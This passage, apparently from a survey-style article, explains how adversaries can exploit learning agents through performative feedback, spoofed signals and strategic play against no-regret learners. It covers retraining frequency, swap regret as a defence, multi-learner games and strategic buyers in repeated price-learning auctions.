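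Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study when such intervals remain valid once retraining has settled. They define sensitivity, L, as the most that the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee 90% coverage in every such environment unless it sometimes gives the useless answer that anything is possible. If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

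Their lending example suggests how gaming could break the guarantee. In it, the sensitivity is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment, multiplied by the highest density of applicants at any score. If the effect is 0.3 and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the sensitivity is 0.3 and the lender needs about twice the usual data. The example keeps applicants' scores fixed, but if gaming raised the density near the cutoff to five times that of the even spread, the sensitivity could reach 1.5.

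Signals that are easy to fake cause the same problem. In another of their examples, halving the cost of manipulation doubles how far people shift their features. False orders cost so little that a trading agent probably can't assume a sensitivity below 1.

### Agents whose actions change what they see

A trading or game-playing agent also influences which situations it meets, so its data depend on its policy in two ways. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that randomising over past policies is then less powerful, guaranteeing only local stability when nothing is assumed about the response. Local stability weights each situation by how often the agent's current policies lead to it, so a mistake in a situation the agent never reaches has no weight. KataGo's misjudgement of rings was this kind of mistake, because rings hardly ever arose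 in self-play.

Global stability compares the mixture with every alternative policy, including those that lead to unfamiliar situations. Mandal proves that the agent can get close to global stability if there is a limit on how far its choice of policy can shift what happens next. The remaining gap grows with this limit, and no method can eliminate it when the agent learns only from its own experience. Mandal notes that opponents may change their policies adversarially when the agent changes its own. If an opponent can react freely, the shift may exceed any useful limit.

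Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic (2025), in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, allow a bounded share of the data to be arbitrary but assume the environment otherwise responds smoothly to the policy. Ordinary retraining averages all the data, so one extreme value can greatly distort the result. Their method finds the median, discards the values furthest from it and averages the rest. The resulting policy is near a stable one, and the error from corruption grows with the square root of the corrupted share.

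The experiment used an agent moving around an eight-by-eight grid. With 1% of the data corrupted, larger false rewards made ordinary retraining swing more widely but hardly affected the robust version. Corrupting a larger share of the data harmed both methods.

This defence suits fabricated records, which have no bearing on what the agent will face next. It is less suited to signals that are valid but misleading. Spoofers can give false orders ordinary sizes and prices, so the method may not discard them. If it does discard them, the agent learns to act well in a market without spoofers, even though it will still face them the next day.

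### How often to retrain

Frequent retraining works best against tricks that are expensive to develop. Suppose a new trick costs $50,000 to develop and earns $20,000 a day until the agent retrains. If the agent retrains weekly, the adversary can earn $140,000, for a profit of $90,000. If it retrains daily, the adversary earns only $20,000 and loses $30,000. This assumes that one round of retraining removes the weakness, which it did not do for KataGo. Frequent retraining also doesn't help when a new variant costs almost nothing, as when a spoofer changes the size of its orders.

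The agent also needs feedback showing that it was misled. A market maker can see within seconds that the price didn't fall, but a lender may wait months for a borrower to default. Retraining the lender's model every night would mostly add data on applicants whose loans haven't yet had time to default.

An agent that retrains more often usually has less data for each round, unless it keeps its older data. Keeping older data also helps against an adversary that waits. An agent trained only on a quiet month forgets what it learned from the previous month's false orders, just as the simulated runner that retrained only against its adversary forgot how to play ordinary opponents. But if the agent weights old data too heavily, it will be slow to learn to recognize a new trick, and the adversary will have longer to profit from it.

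## Adversaries who exploit how an agent learns

Some agents adjust after every decision, not only when they are retrained. A bidding program may raise its bid after losing an auction, and a pricing program may cut its price after a customer refuses. An adversary that meets such an agent repeatedly can choose its early moves to create a weakness through what the agent learns, whereas the adversaries that beat KataGo had to find one left over from training.

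### Regret and the Stackelberg value

Game theorists study this as a game that two players repeat for many rounds. In each round both choose an action, and the agent then sees what each of its own actions would have earned. Its regret is the gap between its record and the best it could have done by never varying its action:

regret = total payoff of the best single action in hindsight − agent's actual total

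An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the adversary does. A standard method, multiplicative weights, picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a fixed factor for every unit of payoff the action would have earned. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret after n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n), according to a review by Hartline (2026), *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.02.

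Multiplicative weights and many similar methods are mean-based, meaning they almost never play an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's.

The benchmark for the adversary is the Stackelberg value, the most it can earn per round by committing to a fixed, possibly randomized strategy and letting the agent respond as well as it can. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that under mild conditions an adversary can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner by playing a suitable fixed strategy and waiting for the agent to learn the best response. They then asked whether an adversary could earn more by changing its strategy over time.

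### Building a habit and exploiting it

In their example game, the adversary chooses Top or Bottom and the agent chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first, then the adversary's. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus whose exact size doesn't matter.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1, 0 | −1, −2 | 0, −2 |
| Bottom | −1, 0 | 1, −2 | 0, 2 |

The adversary gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the agent plays Right. But the agent's best response to Bottom is Mid, and the adversary then loses 2. To make Right a best response, the adversary has to play Top at least half the time, so its expected payoff against Right is at most 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

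Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the agent always plays the action with the highest total so far. (A mean-based learner does nearly the same but shifts more gradually.) The adversary plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

| Rounds | Adversary plays | Agent plays | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Adversary earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
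| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

Mid is the best response throughout the second half, but the agent never plays it because Mid starts that half 500 points behind. The adversary averages 0.9 per round instead of 0. With a smaller bonus and a longer game, the average approaches 1. Deng and colleagues show that the same two-phase plan works against every mean-based learner.

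The adversary plays Top for the first 500 moves so that the agent will later judge Mid by results that no longer apply, which makes these moves valid but misleading signals.

The agent earned 50 points from Left, lost them and then earned nothing. Its regret is exactly zero, because no single action would have ended above zero either. An auditor who checked only regret would conclude that the agent had learned perfectly.

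### Judging each action by its own rounds

Swap regret, a stricter test, measures how much the agent would have gained by choosing a replacement for each action and using it every time it had played that action. In the example, the agent could have gained 450 points by replacing all 450 uses of Right with Mid.

If the agent's average swap regret shrinks towards zero, Deng and colleagues prove, the adversary's average payoff can't stay above the Stackelberg value. The idea of the proof is to sort the rounds by what the agent did:

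1. Take all the rounds in which the agent played a particular action, and work out how often the adversary played each of its own actions in them.
2. The agent's action must be nearly a best response to that mix. Otherwise a swap would have gained a lot, and swap regret would be high.
3. The adversary could therefore have committed to that mix in advance and received nearly the same response, so in these rounds it earned at most about the Stackelberg value.
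4. This holds for every action the agent used often, so it also holds for the average over the whole game.

Step 2 fails for the agent in the example because the adversary played Bottom whenever the agent played Right. An agent with low swap regret would start a new tally when it switched to Right. As Hartline explains, Mid would look better in that tally almost at once, and the adversary would start losing 2 per round.

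Such agents are practical to build. One method runs a separate no-regret learner for each action. Each learner chooses a replacement for its action, and the agent plays a mix of actions that stays the same when all the replacements are applied.

An agent can't get the same protection from a weaker condition. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that if a learner can be led into a total swap regret of R, there is some game in which an adversary earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value allows. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) adds that in some games another learning rule does at least as well as multiplicative weights against every opponent and much better against some. No rule has this advantage over a no-swap-regret learner. The paper also cites work on contracts in which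 both sides gain when the learner is open to manipulation, so resisting manipulation isn't always in the agent's interest.

Ordinary no-regret learning is enough in two cases. The first is when the adversary's gain is always the agent's loss, which covers any adversary that only wants to do harm. The second is when the agent has just two actions, A and B. In hindsight, it could have replaced A with B, B with A, or both at once, and the gain from doing both is the sum of the other two gains. So if neither single replacement would have helped much, making both wouldn't have helped much either.

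### A high ceiling and a slow approach

Limiting the adversary to the Stackelberg value does little to protect the agent if that value is high. In the earlier equilibrium example, the market maker gains $10 by following a genuine sell signal and loses $20 by following a false one, while each false display costs the adversary $5. The adversary earns nothing in that equilibrium.

Suppose each round brings one genuine signal and one chance to display a false one. If the adversary commits to displaying false orders in just under half of the rounds, just under a third of all signals are false, and the agent's best response is to follow every signal. The adversary then collects $20 minus its $5 on each false order, or nearly $7,500 over 1,000 rounds, while the agent gains almost nothing. The adversary can lead any no-regret learner to this outcome, including one with no swap regret.

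The agent could do better by not learning and instead committing to follow slightly less than a quarter of the signals. False orders would then be unprofitable, and the agent would earn almost $2,500 from the genuine ones. But its regret would be high, because with no false orders it could have earned $10,000 by following every signal. A no-regret learner would therefore follow more signals, and the false orders would return. The agent would also need to know the adversary's costs to make this commitment.

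The ceiling may also apply only after many rounds. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of zero in which the agent loses very little by choosing the action the adversary wants. Suppose, for illustration, that this wrong choice costs the agent one cent and earns the adversary a dollar. An agent that chooses wrongly half the time has an average regret of only half a cent, but the adversary makes an average of 50 cents a round. If the agent has to allow for payoffs of up to a dollar, Hartline's bound on swap regret, 2√(k ln k / n) for k actions and n rounds, falls to half a cent only after about 220,000 rounds. The bound also requires k times as many rounds as the bound on ordinary regret, which matters for an agent with hundreds of possible actions.

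Even when one side's gain is the other's loss, an adversary can profit while the agent is still learning. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, studied a family of learning methods that includes multiplicative weights. In these methods, a step size η sets how strongly the agent reacts to each result. If the agent starts with some bad actions, the adversary can play a fixed strategy and collect a surplus of order 1/η while the agent gives them up. In most games, the adversary can instead keep alternating so that the agent always reacts too late, which yields a surplus of order ηT over T rounds. Ignoring constants, over 10,000 rounds a step size of 0.001 allows a surplus of 1,000 from the fixed strategy and 10 from alternating, while a step size of 0.1 reverses these figures. The best compromise is 0.01, which allows 100 from each. If the step size is chosen this way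 for the length of the game, the surplus per round approaches zero as games get longer.

### Private information and several stages

The theorem about swap regret covers games in which each side picks from a list of actions. In a Bayesian game, the agent also has private information, such as what an item is worth to its user. Mansour and colleagues found simple Bayesian games in which an adversary beats the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round, even when the agent runs a separate no-swap-regret learner for each possible value. The theorem's proof fails here because each learner groups the rounds by its own actions. These groups differ between learners, so they need not correspond to any single commitment by the adversary.

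In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) found a condition that determines whether an adversary can exploit an agent, both in these games and in games with several stages, such as bargaining. The agent can't be exploited if and only if it has low "profile swap regret". Roughly, this means that the average record of play can be described as a mixture of situations, in each of which the adversary sticks to one strategy and the agent responds nearly as well as it can.

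Developers can use efficient algorithms to build agents that meet this condition. These algorithms limit the adversary's total excess gain to the order of √(dT), where d measures the size of the game and T is the number of rounds, so the limit per round halves each time the game gets four times as long. However, calculating the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard, so an auditor may be unable to tell from the record of a large game how badly someone manipulated an agent without this protection.

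### Two learners that lean the same way

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a group. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) show this with a small matching game. In every round, an adversary and two learners each choose 0 or 1. A learner earns a point if it matches the adversary, and the adversary earns a point if the learners differ. Both learners use the same no-swap-regret method but draw their random choices independently.

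If each learner plays 1 with probability p, their actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. The adversary therefore wants to keep both learners undecided.

No fixed strategy is good at making the two learners choose differently. If the adversary favours 1, both learn to play 1. If it tosses a fair coin every round, one number will still be ahead for long stretches by chance. Both learners see this and favour the same number, so they differ less than half the time.

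If the adversary instead alternates between 0 and 1, the numbers of 0s and 1s it has played never differ by more than one. The learners stay almost undecided and choose differently in nearly half of the rounds. The adversary gains by varying its play, even though both learners have negligible swap regret.

The adversary's gain is small. Collina and colleagues prove an advantage of only about one point per 85,000 rounds over every fixed strategy, though their formulas suggest that the true figure is between one and two points per 100 rounds. The learners also lose nothing, since they match the adversary about half the time whether it alternates or tosses a coin. The game shows that the two-player theorem doesn't extend to groups. How much a group could lose in a realistic market is still unclear.

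Their motivating case is a marketplace owner facing many sellers that use pricing algorithms. If the sellers could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner and the two-player theorem would apply, but competitors may not trust one another, and regulators restrict what they may share. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the group without shared randomness, as long as every seller uses them. The algorithms must find a Nash equilibrium in every round, which is computationally hard. The paper proves that no efficient alternative works for all games unless finding an equilibrium is easier than researchers believe.

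### Buyers who teach a seller low prices

An adversary's reason to teach an agent something false is most obvious in pricing. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013), a seller of online advertising space offers the same buyer one slot after another. The buyer accepts or refuses each price, and the seller doesn't know what a slot is worth to the buyer.

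Suppose a slot is worth 80 cents to the buyer, who refuses every price above 10 cents. A no-regret seller learns that higher prices earn nothing and soon charges about 10 cents. It has almost no regret, because 10 cents was the best price given those refusals. Amin and colleagues say the guarantee holds but "seems fairly useless". A seller that learns faster reaches the low price sooner.

They propose a different measure, strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer who accepted every worthwhile offer. Whether a seller can keep it low depends on the buyer's patience. One of their algorithms starts at the highest possible price, cuts it by a fixed percentage after each refusal and never raises it. A buyer who refuses loses a slot now but makes every later slot cheaper, so a buyer who cares more about the future holds out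 longer. The table applies this to the 80-cent buyer, with a starting price of $1. The horizon is the sum of the weights the buyer puts on all rounds, so a buyer with a horizon of 10 cares little about anything much more than 10 rounds away.

| Price cut per refusal | Buyer's horizon | Refusals before the buyer accepts | Price from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 rounds | 31 | 73 cents |
| 1% | 100 rounds | 91 | 40 cents |
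| 0.1% | 100 rounds | 318 | 73 cents |

Smaller price cuts make refusing less worthwhile for the buyer, but the seller then goes longer without sales. The seller can bear this only if it is more patient than the buyer. Amin and colleagues prove that for any pricing algorithm, some buyer makes the seller lose at least a twelfth of the buyer's horizon, with values scaled between 0 and 1. If the buyer values the last round as much as the first, the horizon is the full number of rounds, and the seller's loss per round never shrinks to zero.

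They argue that advertisers are often impatient because, for example, an advertisement for a film is almost worthless long after the film's release. They also cite evidence that bidders in search advertising auctions behaved strategically and reduced the seller's revenue. The danger comes from large, regular buyers. A buyer who appears only once has no reason to refuse a good price, so a seller can learn safely from a stream of new customers.

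### How far the theorems reach

Few deployed agents are known to use these algorithms. A language model's weights normally stay fixed between decisions, so a trading agent built on one doesn't update as the theorems describe. If the agent keeps notes on past trades and reads them before the next one, it may still come to favour whatever has paid best so far. It would then have the weakness of a mean-based learner without any guarantee of low regret.

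The theory fits automated bidding and pricing better. Hartline notes that sellers on Amazon, eBay, Airbnb and Google Ads use algorithms, some supplied by the marketplace, and that bids in frequent advertising auctions move in cycles and generally look as if programs produced them. Models that assume low regret have also been better than classical methods at predicting how bidders react to changed conditions. This suggests that low regret describes such bidders reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether they have low swap regret, which their protection depends on.

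Real agents also see less than the theorems assume. A trader never finds out what would have happened if it had placed a different order. No-regret methods exist for agents that see only the results of their own actions, but these methods have to keep trying actions that look bad. With 100 actions, the best regret bound Hartline quotes for them is about 13 times as high as the bound for an agent that sees the results of every action.

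The theory assumes that the adversary knows the payoffs and the agent's update rule, which an outsider would have to work out by experiment. Even with this knowledge, planning can be hard. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that no efficient method can always come close to the best plan against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP. But this result concerns the best plan in the hardest games. An adversary doesn't need such a plan to refuse high prices as a buyer, or to play Top for a while and then switch to Bottom.
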